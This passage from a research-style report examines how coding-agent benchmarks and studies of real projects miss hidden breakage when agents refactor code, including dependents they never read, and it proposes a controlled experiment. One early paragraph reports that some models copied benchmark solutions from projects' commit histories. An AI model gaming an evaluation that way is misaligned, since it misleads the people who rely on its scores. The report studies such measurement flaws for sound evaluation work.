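Neither reason involves broken dependents. The review was also unlikely to find them, because it covered only tasks that a model often failed. If a test accepts patches that break something, models will appear to solve that task, so the review would have skipped it.

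Contamination does matter for partial context, because an agent that remembers the developers' patch can edit the right files without reading much. Partial reading would then look safer in its log than it is.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, but later audited its 731 public tasks too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. CodeTaste avoids such copying by deleting the history and cutting off network access before the agent starts.

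### The latest published scores

| Benchmark | Top published score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Not named by OpenAI | February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's figure | 80.3% | Not named by OpenAI | 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Scale Labs' leaderboard | 61.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 | Undated |
| SWE-Refactor, compound tasks | 39.4% | GPT-5.1-Codex | February 2026 |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 41.2% | GPT-5.2 | 2026 |
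| CodeTaste, detailed instructions | 69.6% | GPT-5.2 | 2026 |
| SWE Atlas Refactoring | 54.8% | Claude Fable 5 | After the launch in May 2026 |
| Needle in the Repo | 57.1% | GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 |

RefactorBench is missing because its published results are for GPT-4o, a much older model. The two SWE-bench Pro figures probably differ because they come from different models and harnesses. Scale Labs ran the top entries on its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard in the simple mini-SWE-agent harness.

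Most of these scores probably understate what current agents can do. On a random sample of 30 SWE Atlas refactoring tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from under 20% to 45% in eight months. GPT-5.2, which has the top score on both ProMax and CodeTaste, has had several successors.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the newest benchmark in the table, grades whether maintainers of open-source projects could accept a patch. It is not specific to refactoring, and a patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Higher standards and larger tasks cut scores sharply from the previous version. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version. Some criteria may well cover broken dependents, but a single weighted score would not show how often agents break them.

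### Wrong edits

Benchmarks catch wrong edits better than other breaks because their tests concentrate on the code that the task is about, but they still miss some wrong edits. In SWE-bench Pro, the supervised automated review found that the main fault in 4.1% of tasks was tests that check too little of the requested feature, which can let an incomplete fix pass. The human engineers put the figure at 9.4%, or roughly 69 of the 731 tasks. PROBE and SWE-ABS exposed similar gaps in SWE-bench Verified. On SWE Refactor Bench, other agents found faults in 60 of 88 migrations that had passed every fixed check.

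The way a benchmark counts test failures can also hide a wrong edit. Scale Labs compares results test by test, so a submission fails if even one test that used to pass now fails. Thillen and colleagues compare totals. They run the suite five times on the original program and five times on the developers' refactored version. An agent's patch passes if the number of failing tests is no higher than the highest in those ten runs and the number of passing tests is no lower than the lowest.

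This protects agents from flaky tests, which sometimes fail even when the code is correct, but it can also let real breakage through. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests, of which 10 fail on the original program and 14 on the developers' version. An agent whose patch leaves the first 10 failing and breaks four more would pass. The rule for admitting a project was also lenient, requiring at least 10 tests, of which only 30% had to pass. The average task has about 1,639 tests, so most suites are probably much better than that minimum.

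Even under this rule, many CodeTaste submissions failed. With detailed instructions, 76% of GPT-5.2's patches passed the test check, against 47% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thillen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to editing style, based on case studies. GPT-5.2 made individual changes, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the repository. Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests more often, but this did not make up for its careless edits.

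Larger edits also tended to break more. In a separate track, the agents received only a vague description of the problem area, averaging 38 characters. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Sonnet 4.5 produced patches two to three times as large when they wrote a plan first. The share of patches that passed the tests fell by up to 23 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had no such drop, so a strong enough agent may be able to make larger changes without breaking more.

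### Missed sites

Current refactoring benchmarks have a good chance of catching a site the agent missed if the developers changed it in their own patch. SWE-Bench ProMax provides the most direct evidence.

Shi and colleagues started with 29,782 commits made after January 2025. Each commit changed both tests and other code, and its message contained "refactor" but not "bug fix". The researchers discarded tasks that changed only one file or were too simple. Experts then rewrote every task description with help from a language model, and reviewed the tests. The remaining 170 tasks come from 70 repositories in seven programming languages.

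Six models attempted every task in two harnesses:

| Model | Solved in mini-SWE-agent | Average steps | Solved in OpenHands | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 25 | 41.2% | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 100 | 38.8% | 118 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 109 | 36.5% | 114 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 155 | 36.5% | 141 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | 85 | 32.9% | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 58 | 19.4% | 51 |

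The harness made a big difference. GPT-5.2 solved almost twice as many tasks in OpenHands and took more than four times as many steps. Longer runs do not fully explain the improvement, because Qwen3.5 also did much better in OpenHands with slightly fewer steps.

The clearest sign that agents missed sites is how few files they changed. Ninety per cent of the developers' patches changed about 20 files or fewer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, the only models in this comparison, the 90th percentile was about 10 files. This difference in percentiles does not mean that an agent edited 10 files whenever the developers edited 20.

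A file that an agent left unchanged isn't necessarily broken. Shi and colleagues include documentation and test data among the places that agents tended to miss, and an agent can sometimes do the same job with fewer edits. Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to missed sites, because many tasks require more than refactoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 43.5% of the tasks as partly adding a feature and 41.2% as partly fixing a bug. We therefore can't tell from the file counts alone how many failures incomplete refactoring caused, though Shi and colleagues plausibly call it the dominant failure.

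The tests caught these failures, so the 41.2% already reflects them. Any hidden breakage would be among the tasks counted as solved.

The published results also don't show whether the agents had read the call sites they missed. Shi and colleagues describe the problem as "not a matter of failing to find the right files", because agents often found the core files, but those agents may never have opened the outlying call sites. An agent that read a call site and forgot it needs a different remedy from one that never found it.

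CodeTaste can catch some missed sites even without a test. Tasks have an average of 63 patterns of old code that should disappear and 18 patterns of new code that should appear. If one copy of an old pattern remains anywhere in the repository, the agent gets no credit for that pattern. The final score is the share of patterns the agent got right, or 0 if the patch fails the test check. GPT-5.2 got 89% of the patterns right on average, and Sonnet 4.5 got 67%.

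In the shop, a rule could search for code that calls parse_price and divides the result by 100. It would find a direct call the agent forgot to update but, like a static call graph, would miss the invoice export and the accounting program.

SWE Atlas has Claude Opus 4.5 judge submissions against criteria written by experts. The criteria name the functions to create, the old code to remove and mistakes to avoid, such as changing a function's parameters without updating every caller. For models in mini-SWE-agent, 65 to 75% of submissions passed the tests, but the share that met all the essential criteria ranged from under 35% for weaker models to 55% for stronger ones. Common reasons for failing were creating a new module without connecting it to all the code that should use it, and leaving the old version in place.

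The judge grades the agent's changes, which don't include call sites the agent never touched. The judge can probably spot such an omission only if the criteria include the site or the expected number of sites. How well this check works therefore depends on how thoroughly the experts searched for callers when they wrote the criteria.

### Code that passes now and may break later

Some of the faults that these extra checks reveal do not change behaviour. In one task from Needle in the Repo, a program already has code that reads and validates search filters, and the agent has to accept filters in a second format. It can convert the new format and pass it to the existing code, or write a separate validator. Both may work at first. The hidden check rejects the separate validator, because a developer who later changes one copy may forget the other. All 23 combinations of model and setup failed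 this task.

Zhu and colleagues report that 64 of 483 attempts (13.3%) passed every behavioural test but failed the structural check. The paper's per-task counts add up to only 32 (6.6%), so the true figure is uncertain. These failures are not hidden breakage. In the task with the most of them, agents wrote a separate addition function for each type of number instead of one general function, and every caller still got the right answer.

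The projects are small and the agents could read any file, so the results provide little evidence about how agents work with partial context. But the method could work for testing hidden breakage. An evaluator could build a task around one likely mistake, such as overlooking a caller that depends on an error, and write a held-back test for that mistake.

### Unread dependents

Current benchmarks probably miss many breaks in dependent code that the agent never read, though nobody has measured how many. SWE-bench Verified is the weakest at catching them, because it leaves out tests in files that the developers did not edit. Wang and colleagues added those tests and found failures, some of which were presumably in code that neither the developers nor the agent had changed.

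SWE-Refactor and CodeTaste both run the project's full test suite, which is a clear improvement. SWE-Refactor also contains only pure refactorings, which makes it easier to decide what counts as a break, since no test result should change because of a new feature. Xu and colleagues used automated tools to exclude commits with other changes and checked 200 of the tasks by hand.

But its tasks are a poor test of partial context. Each one concerns a single method, and the benchmark supplies that method's callers and callees, so the model does not have to find the dependents itself. CodeTaste's tasks are large enough for unread code to matter, but even a full suite would miss all three of the shop's breaks. SWE-CI has the same limit.

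### Does removing "overly broad" tests remove useful checks?

Deng and colleagues had people review the tests in SWE-bench Pro and drop any that were irrelevant to the task description or too broad. For ProMax, Shi and colleagues removed tests of behaviour beyond the scope of the refactoring. Both steps are meant to be fair to agents, which should not fail for ignoring a requirement that nobody gave them.

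OpenAI's example of such a test is clearly unfair. The developers of SymPy had fixed three problems in one function with a single change, but the SWE-bench Verified task described only one of them. Agents that fixed the described problem failed tests for the other two.

A test of an unread dependent can look just as irrelevant. If a task description mentions only parse_price, a reviewer may see no reason to keep a test of the reorder budget. Yet an agent does not need to know about the reorder budget to pass that test. It only has to leave the budget as it was. The result on the old program helps to tell fair tests from unfair ones:

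| What the test expects | Result on the old program | Fair to keep? |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for a second bug that the task never mentions | Fails | No |
| A reorder budget of 400,000 cents, as before | Passes | Yes |
| parse_price to return 4000, when the task asks for 40.00 | Passes | No, because the task asks for a new result |

The claim that these reviews removed useful checks is an inference, because neither team has published how many tests it removed or what they covered. Deng and colleagues say in one place that their review covered all tests, and in another that it covered the fail-to-pass tests. If reviewers looked only at fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old program, they removed no regression tests. Shi and colleagues also had experts state in each task description which behaviour must stay the same, so their review may have kept tests of that behaviour.

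The teams could settle this with data they probably still have. They could run every discarded test that passes on both the original program and the developers' version against the patches that agents submitted. If a patch that the benchmark had accepted fails one of these tests, it is likely a case of hidden breakage that the review let through.

In its review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used the term "wide" for tests that check requirements missing from the task description. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, it called the same category "underspecified prompts". The newer term places the fault in the task description, which suggests adding the missing requirement instead of deleting the test.

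The requirement added to a refactoring task should not reveal which dependent code the agent needs to check. An instruction to keep the reorder budget unchanged shows the agent which dependent to open, and finding it was the difficult part. "Keep all other behaviour the same" makes the test fair without identifying the dependent. Existing task descriptions are often much more detailed. Those in ProMax average 685 tokens and specify which components should change, and SWE-bench Pro lists requirements based on its tests. Agents that work from a developer's short request probably have to find more of the affected code on their own.

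### What the benchmarks record about reading

None of the scores depends on which dependent sites the agent opened. SWE Atlas comes closest to measuring this. Scale Labs split the commands that agents ran in mini-SWE-agent into individual searches, file operations and test runs. Models that searched and read more tended to solve more refactoring tasks, and they edited a larger share of the files that needed changes.

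This fits the idea that partial context causes breakage, but it is weak evidence because the comparison is between models, and a stronger model may both explore more and write better code. A count of commands also doesn't show what the agent saw. Ten searches in the checkout code, for example, would add ten to the total even if the agent never saw the invoice export.

Benchmark developers could calculate read coverage for existing tasks from the agents' logs, but they would first need a list of the sites that depend on the refactored code. SWE-Refactor already lists direct callers, and ProMax could start from the sites that developers changed. Both would still need to add sites that call the code indirectly or use its output.

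## What is known about hidden breakage in real projects?

Records from real projects show that agents refactor often and that people sometimes have to repair the results. The published studies do not measure how often an agent breaks code it has not read. Most of them draw on AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, so they share its gaps. The pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier, before any current model was released.

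### Refactoring that the commit message leaves out

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 14,998 commits by agents in 1,613 Java projects. RefactoringMiner found 51,412 refactorings in 5,789 of these commits. The researchers then checked each commit message for 87 words and phrases that developers use when they refactor:

| Commit message | Commits with a refactoring | Refactorings | Average per commit |
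|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions refactoring | 3,907 | 32,611 (63.4%) | 8.3 |
| Does not mention it | 1,882 | 18,801 (36.6%) | 10.0 |

Commits whose messages don't mention refactoring contain at least as many refactorings on average as those whose messages do, so the unmentioned refactorings are not just isolated renames, though a few very large commits may raise both averages. The 36.6% figure is probably too low because the list of phrases includes common words such as "add", "fix" and "change", so a message like "Fix login error" counts as mentioning refactoring.

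A reviewer who expects a login fix has little reason to check the callers of a method that the same commit moves. In the commits that did mention refactoring, 52.4% of the refactorings changed only the signature of a class, method or field, which often requires changes to the calling code. Another 20.0% changed both a signature and the code inside. Projects merged 86.9% of the pull requests. But Horikawa and colleagues compared measures such as class length before and after each commit and did not compare behaviour, so we can't tell how many of these refactorings broke anything.

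In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Banik and colleagues (2026) searched changes to Python files for interface edits that could break callers, such as a removed function or a new required parameter. Overall, agents made such edits less often than people (3.5% of file changes against 7.4%), but when refactoring they made them more often (6.7% against 4.4%). The search did not establish whether any code used the old interface, or whether the agent had updated every caller. It would also miss changes in behaviour that leave the interface the same.

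### Unrequested refactoring in bug fixes

An issue in the balatro-rs project asked for the removal of three lines of unused code, and an agent responded with 16,881 lines of changes in 89 files. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case, but its measurements suggest that the case is unusual. The study covered 3,691 agent-written patches for 128 Java issues in a benchmark, and none of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring. Agents refactored in 21.4% of their patches, and developers did so in 36.7% of their own patches for the same issues. In 10.7% of cases, the agent refactored and the developers had not.

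Patches with refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling than patches without it, after controlling for the task, the model, the agent software and the size of the patch. For example, if a patch without refactoring had a 50% chance of compiling, a comparable patch with refactoring would have about a 30% chance. Refactoring was not significantly associated with whether a patch resolved the issue. Since a patch that does not compile cannot pass its tests, many of the patches that failed to compile might not have resolved the issue even if they had compiled. These associations may not be causal, because an agent that is struggling with a task may both refactor more and make more mistakes.

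Method refactorings had the worst results, with much lower odds of both compiling and resolving the issue. In Jackson-databind, a Java library, one agent added a third parameter to an existing method instead of writing a second version of it. A parent class required the two-parameter version, so the build failed. In Python, the same mistake might surface only when some code called the method with two arguments. Tian and colleagues used the benchmark's tests to judge whether a patch was correct, so their results do not rule out hidden breakage in the patches that passed. Their twelve models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are far behind current ones.

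### What maintainers reject

Maintainers know their projects and can notice problems that tests miss. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. They accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

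This does not mean that half of the patches broke something. The maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue or contains a bug.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something else in the repository.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose or ignores the project's standards.

Only the second reason directly concerns damage to other code. METR charts the reasons for each model without stating the percentages. Style clearly accounts for some of the rejections, since METR attributes most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to better code quality. The maintainers probably missed some breakage, because they could not run the projects' automated checks and judged mainly by reading. The tasks were also small. The developers' own patches changed about 17 lines on average, so the review provides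 little evidence about large refactorings.

Reviewers sometimes spot code that an agent should have updated but didn't. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a broad change that Codex made to a project called Kiln. A reviewer asked for an update to "the return types on the concrete class implementations too", and the change took about two weeks to merge.

Many rejected pull requests never get this much attention. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 that projects had not merged. They could still open 562 and labelled each with its main reason:

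| Main reason | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed build or tests | 99 | 18% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Other | 59 | 10% |

The projects' own checks revealed the 99 failures, so these were not hidden breakage. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a different study in which functional failures were the main problem among rejected pull requests that had review comments. The two results are compatible, because reviewers can hardly report a fault in code they never looked at. Rejected code also does no damage in use, so researchers have to look for hidden breakage in merged pull requests.

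### Fixes and reversions after a merge

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days, looking for later fixes that changed at least one of the same files. People and a language model then checked whether each fix repaired the original change. Of the pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. The odds of needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's changes in the same projects and period (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

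Reversions, in which a project undoes a change, give a less consistent picture. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared agents with people by pull request, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) did so by commit:

| Source | Measure | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% (five agents) | 2.3% |
| Kraishan | Pull request reverted | 6.1% (Codex) | 11.5% |
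| Kraishan | Pull request reverted | 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commit reverted | 1.1% (Claude Code) | 1.6% |

The revert rate for people alone ranges from 1.6% to 11.5%, so the choice of projects and the counting method matter at least as much as who wrote the code. A project may also revert working code because its plans changed.

None of these measures is good at detecting damage to code that the agent never opened. Suppose the shop discovers at the end of the month that its invoices show 0.40 instead of 40.00, and a developer fixes the invoice export by deleting the division by 100. The agent never edited that file, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' method would not link the fix to the agent's change. They acknowledge missing such fixes and any that take longer than 30 days. They argue that the comparison with people is still fair because the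 same rules apply to both, but it is fair only if agents and people leave a similar share of their breaks in files they did not edit. If agents leave a larger share there, the 1.62 is too low.

SZZ, the standard method for tracing a bug to its origin, has the same weakness. It attributes the bug to the commit that last edited the lines changed by the fix. For the invoice export, that would be the commit that first added the division by 100, which was correct at the time. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* uses a simpler version that attributes the bug to the previous commit to the same file. By this measure, Claude Code's commits came just before a bug fix only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. The simpler version agreed with standard SZZ in 99% of the cases compared, but this is little reassurance because neither method would attribute the shop's bug to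 the agent that caused it.

*AgentSZZ* (2026) improves tracing with an agent that searches a project's history for the cause of a bug. This raised recall over a basic form of SZZ by 23.0% on Linux bugs, but by only 3.9% on bugs from Apache projects. Even a correct trace identifies only the edit that caused the bug, not which files the coding agent had read before making it.

### Production incidents with a public cause

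Companies usually investigate serious outages more closely than ordinary bugs, but they publish few of the results. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes one case. While moving code from one file to another during a refactor, a language model changed a "break", which leaves a loop, to a "continue", which starts the next round. A statement that logged an error then ran in an endless loop and crashed the system. The mistake was in the lines the model was moving, so unread code does not explain the failure.

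Amazon's outages in early 2026 are a weaker example, because on Amazon's account they were not cases of an agent breaking code. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026) reports that an internal briefing note listed the use of generative AI among the contributing factors. An Amazon spokesperson replied that only one outage was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code. Fortune (2026) took the outages as a sign that companies with old, complex codebases will find it harder to gain from AI coding, which may well be true even if Amazon's account is right.

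No public account from 2025 or 2026 appears to trace an outage to dependent code that an agent had not read. This is only weak evidence that such outages are rare, because an investigator would need the agent's log to establish what it had read.

### What projects could log

Much of the necessary data may already exist. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions between developers and agents. To study hidden breakage, a project would need to connect such sessions to what later happened to the code:

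| Event | What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The file, lines and version displayed, including through the shell | Which dependent sites the agent had seen |
| Edit | The session and the merged commit it led to | Which agent run produced the code |
| Check | The tests and reviews before the merge, with their results | Whether the break was hidden |
| Fix or reversion | The site that went wrong and a test that reproduces the fault | Which earlier edit caused it |

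The log can store file names, line numbers and checksums instead of code, which would make it easier for companies to share. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, the agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, so one company's logs could often cover both the mistake and the repair. Horikawa and colleagues also want agents to report the checks they ran and the callers that a refactoring affects. That would help reviewers, but an agent cannot report a caller it never found, so an evaluator would still need the raw log.

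A follow-up study could then work like this:

1. When a project merges an agent's refactoring, researchers list its dependent sites and mark the ones the agent had opened. They do this before anyone knows what broke.
2. For at least a year, they collect every fix and reversion in the project, whichever files it changes. A shorter study could miss code that runs only when the company closes its annual accounts.
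3. For each fix, they write a test that fails just before it and passes just after it.
4. They run the test on older versions, halving the range each time, until they find the commit where it first fails. About ten runs are enough to search 1,000 commits.
5. They compare how often sites broke when the agent had opened them and when it had not.

Step 4 avoids the weakness of SZZ because it tracks behaviour instead of edited lines. In the shop, a test that exports an invoice and expects 40.00 would pass on every working version before the agent's commit and fail from that commit on. Some old versions may no longer build, so the origin of a few breaks would remain unclear.

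The study would have to be large. If 4.5% of merged refactorings needed a fix, and we guess that one in ten of those fixes concerned a site the agent had not opened, 10,000 refactorings would produce about 45 useful cases. Companies that sell coding agents, or use them on a large scale, are best placed to collect that much data.

The comparison in step 5 would also need care. Suppose agents opened 7,000 dependent sites and left 5,000 unopened, and that 14 of the opened sites and 40 of the unopened ones later broke. The rates would be 0.2% and 0.8%, but reading might not explain the difference, because the sites an agent fails to open may be harder to update correctly even for someone who has read them. The counts would also include only the breaks that somebody noticed and fixed. Someone will probably complain about a wrong price on an invoice, but a reorder budget that is too low could be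 mistaken for a cautious decision for months.

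## What experiment would show that partial context causes the breakage?

An experimenter can give the same agent the same refactoring several times, changing only the code it sees, to separate the effect of not reading a site from the site's own difficulty. None of the studies described so far has run the design proposed below, though several provide parts of it.

### What existing experiments provide

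*RefactorPlatform*, an open-source harness, comes closest to supporting such an experiment. It gives every task a fresh workspace and logs the edits, token counts and full transcript of each run. An operator can change the model, the instructions or the agent's search tools and hold everything else fixed.

Qwen3.6-flash succeeded on 73% of RefactorBench's 100 tasks with ordinary terminal tools and on 86% with a search index that splits code at function and class boundaries. An index that ignored those boundaries lowered success to 57%. Across four models, the better index raised success by an average of 9.5 percentage points. The researchers also sorted 112 failures by cause. The agent had missed one or two files in 31 of them and had left out an import or broken a reference in another 26, which together account for 50.9% of the failures.

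These results suggest that finding the right code matters, but they don't show that partial context causes hidden breakage. Each setup ran once per task, so some of the differences may be noise. An index only makes code available to the agent, which may never read it. RefactorBench's checks on the source code can also miss changes in behaviour.

In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) put correct information, such as the places to edit or the code that runs before an error, into the agent's first prompt. They ran each setup three times. With all five kinds of information, agents solved at least 97% of tasks in every pairing of model and benchmark. The study didn't measure what else the agents broke, but its method suits this question well.

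Putting code in the prompt is safer than offering a tool that can find it. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) gave Claude Code a tool that lists the files connected to a given file and told it to use the tool before editing, but the agent did not use it in 58% of runs. On ten tasks whose required files shared no vocabulary with the instructions, the agent opened 76% of those files without the tool and 99% with it. The program had only 40 source files, so an agent can miss code even in a small repository.

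### The four conditions

| Condition | Code the agent can see |
|---|---|
| Edit files only | The files named in the instructions |
| Free search | Any file it chooses to open |
| Sites supplied | As in free search, but every true dependent site is already in the prompt |
| Whole repository | All the code, in the prompt from the start |

The main comparison is between agents that search freely for the affected sites and agents that are given them. If agents introduce a hidden break in 20% of refactorings when they search freely and 10% when they are given the sites, missing code accounts for about half of the broken refactorings under free search.

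The edit-files-only condition would be unfair for some tasks. If the task is to make parse_price return currency units, an agent that can see only that function's file cannot update the callers. Half of the tasks should therefore be ones an agent can complete correctly within the named files, such as tidying up parse_price while keeping its return value in cents. The edit-files-only condition would use only this half. The other tasks require changes elsewhere and would use the remaining conditions.

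Every dependent site must also be reachable by free search. The shop's accounting program would not qualify, because the agent has no access to its repository. Breakage at such a site would show only that the agent lacked access to the code.

The whole-repository condition works only for small projects. *STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) counted 0.15 million tokens in the Python library requests, 0.27 million in Flask and 6.2 million in Django, and the largest context windows it considered hold one million. Across eight bugs in the two smaller projects, a small Claude model named the faulty file in 14 of 16 attempts with the whole repository in its prompt, and in 6 of 24 when it had to search. Finding a faulty file is easier than preserving every behaviour, but the result suggests that the condition is worth including.

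Everything else, including the model version, harness, step limit and instructions, has to stay the same. In *RefactorPlatform*, vaguer instructions lowered Qwen3.6-flash's success from 73% to 48%, a bigger change than the better index made. Feedback matters too. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 15 of 75 Java tasks without compiler errors and on 28 of 33 with them, though the two sets of tasks differed. Agents in all four conditions should therefore be able to run the same visible tests. The test tool should report which tests failed without printing source code, or it would reveal files that the edit-files-only condition is meant to hide.

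The runs should also alternate between conditions. Alonso and colleagues ran their setups one after another and warn that anything that changed over time could have favoured one of them.

### Separating missing code from long prompts

Supplying the dependent sites makes the prompt longer, which may itself cause mistakes. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues added irrelevant text to problems that models could solve. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. The effect may be much smaller in newer models. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% of a set of puzzles with about 99,000 tokens in its prompt and 42.0% with about 791,000, a difference within the noise.

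The size of the effect varies so much that the experiment should measure it. In free search, the prompt can include unrelated code from the same repository, with the same number of tokens as the supplied sites. Both prompts should introduce the added code with the same neutral sentence, saying that some of it may be relevant. The supplied sites should also be mixed with similar functions that don't depend on the edit. Otherwise the agent would learn from the prompt which code to worry about, in addition to seeing the code.

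Padding can change how much an agent searches. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced part of a digest in an agent's context with invented facts of the same length. In all 20 trials, the agent looked up more information than it did with no digest, 18% more on average. If padding makes an agent search more, the agent might find dependent sites it would otherwise have missed. The experiment therefore also needs a condition where the agent searches freely without padding, as it would when developers use it.

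| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Padded free search and sites supplied | The effect of missing dependent code |
| Padded edit files only and padded free search | How much the agent's own searching helps |
| Free search with and without padding | The effect of the padding |
| Sites supplied in a normal and a very long prompt | The effect of length when the agent has all the dependent code |
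| Sites supplied in a very long prompt and whole repository | Whether the agent can pick out the dependent code itself |

The very long prompts would match the length of the whole repository, so the last two comparisons need small projects.

### Planting dependent sites

An evaluator can be certain of knowing every dependent site only for those the evaluator has added. The experiment would use four kinds, each with its own held-back test. In the shop, they might look like this:

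| Kind | Planted site | Held-back test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | A gift-card page that relies on an error for an empty price | Submits an empty price and expects an error |
| Subclass | A wholesale price reader that inherits parse_price | Reads a price list and checks the total |
| Configuration name | A tax report that gets the function's name from a settings file | Runs the report and checks one amount |
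| Data format | A script that reads prices from the nightly JSON file | Writes the file, runs the script and checks the result |

No visible test should check these results, so that a break at a planted site stays hidden if the program still builds. To validate each held-back test, the evaluator can break a copy of the program at one site and confirm that the test fails. The test also has to pass on the original program and on several correct refactorings written in different ways, or it may fail correct work.

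Each task would have twelve planted sites, three of each kind. For every task and condition, one run would use four sites, another eight and a third all twelve. As shown earlier, more sites mean more broken refactorings even when an agent reads everything, so every condition needs the same mix of site counts. The prompts should stay the same length as the number of sites changes. *ProgramDistill* (2026) supports separating the two, since its agents did worse as tasks required more interdependent repairs, even among runs with similar context lengths.

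Planted sites may still differ from real ones, so the evaluator should also use differential tests and agent verifiers to look for breaks in the project's own code. The evaluator should not tell the verifiers which condition produced the code.

The list of natural sites will probably be incomplete. Sehgal and colleagues found that 47.3% of the file pairs they examined, which developers had changed in the same commit, had no connection through imports or test names. Changing together doesn't prove that one file depends on the other, but a list built only from imports could miss a lot. Any natural dependent found only after the runs will have been missing from the sites-supplied prompt. The main result should therefore come from the planted sites, with the natural ones used to check whether the same pattern appears.

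### What to count

An accepted edit is one that changes the code, builds and passes the visible tests. For each condition, the evaluator would report:

- Hidden breakages per accepted edit, and the share of accepted edits with at least one.
- The share of dependent sites broken. In the shop's original example, this is 3/12, or 25%.
- Completion, meaning that the requested restructuring is present in the code.
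- Abstention, meaning that the agent leaves the code unchanged.
- Severity, which the evaluator assigns to each planted site before any agent runs, using the same measures of damage as for counterexamples.

These have to appear together because an agent can break less by doing less. Here are invented results for 100 tasks in each of two conditions:

| | Free search | Sites supplied |
|---|---|---|
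| Finished, nothing broken | 72 | 32 |
| Finished, with a hidden break | 18 | 8 |
| Accepted but unfinished, nothing broken | 5 | 20 |
| No edit | 5 | 40 |
| Edits with a break, as a share of all tasks | 18% | 8% |
| Edits with a break, as a share of accepted edits | 19% | 13% |
| Edits with a break, as a share of finished refactorings | 20% | 20% |

Supplying the sites appears to cut breakage by more than half across all tasks, but it makes no difference among finished refactorings. Even the last row could mislead if the agent had declined the hardest tasks. The first row shows that the developer got fewer sound refactorings, 32 instead of 72.

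A single combined score does not solve this, because the ranking can reverse depending on how the regression rate is defined. Alonso and colleagues suggest multiplying the regression rate by a number greater than one and subtracting the result from the share of issues solved. With a multiplier of 1.5 and the share of failed tests as the regression rate, the agent scores about 22 with their default prompt and about 26 with their map of affected tests. With the share of damaging patches as the regression rate, the scores are about −14 and −22, both lower than the zero an agent would get for submitting nothing.

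Agents in every condition should also get the same instruction about when to leave code unchanged, because that instruction can affect whether they make necessary edits. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents on code whose bug someone had already fixed. When the prompt told them to check for the bug and make no change if it was gone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%. But when the bug was only partly fixed, the same prompt led it to make an edit in just 18.7% of cases.

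### How many runs it would take

With independent runs, the number needed in each condition to tell two break rates apart is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the conditions were equal, the experiment would give a false positive 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 10% and 20%, n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per condition.

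| Break rates to tell apart | Independent runs per condition |
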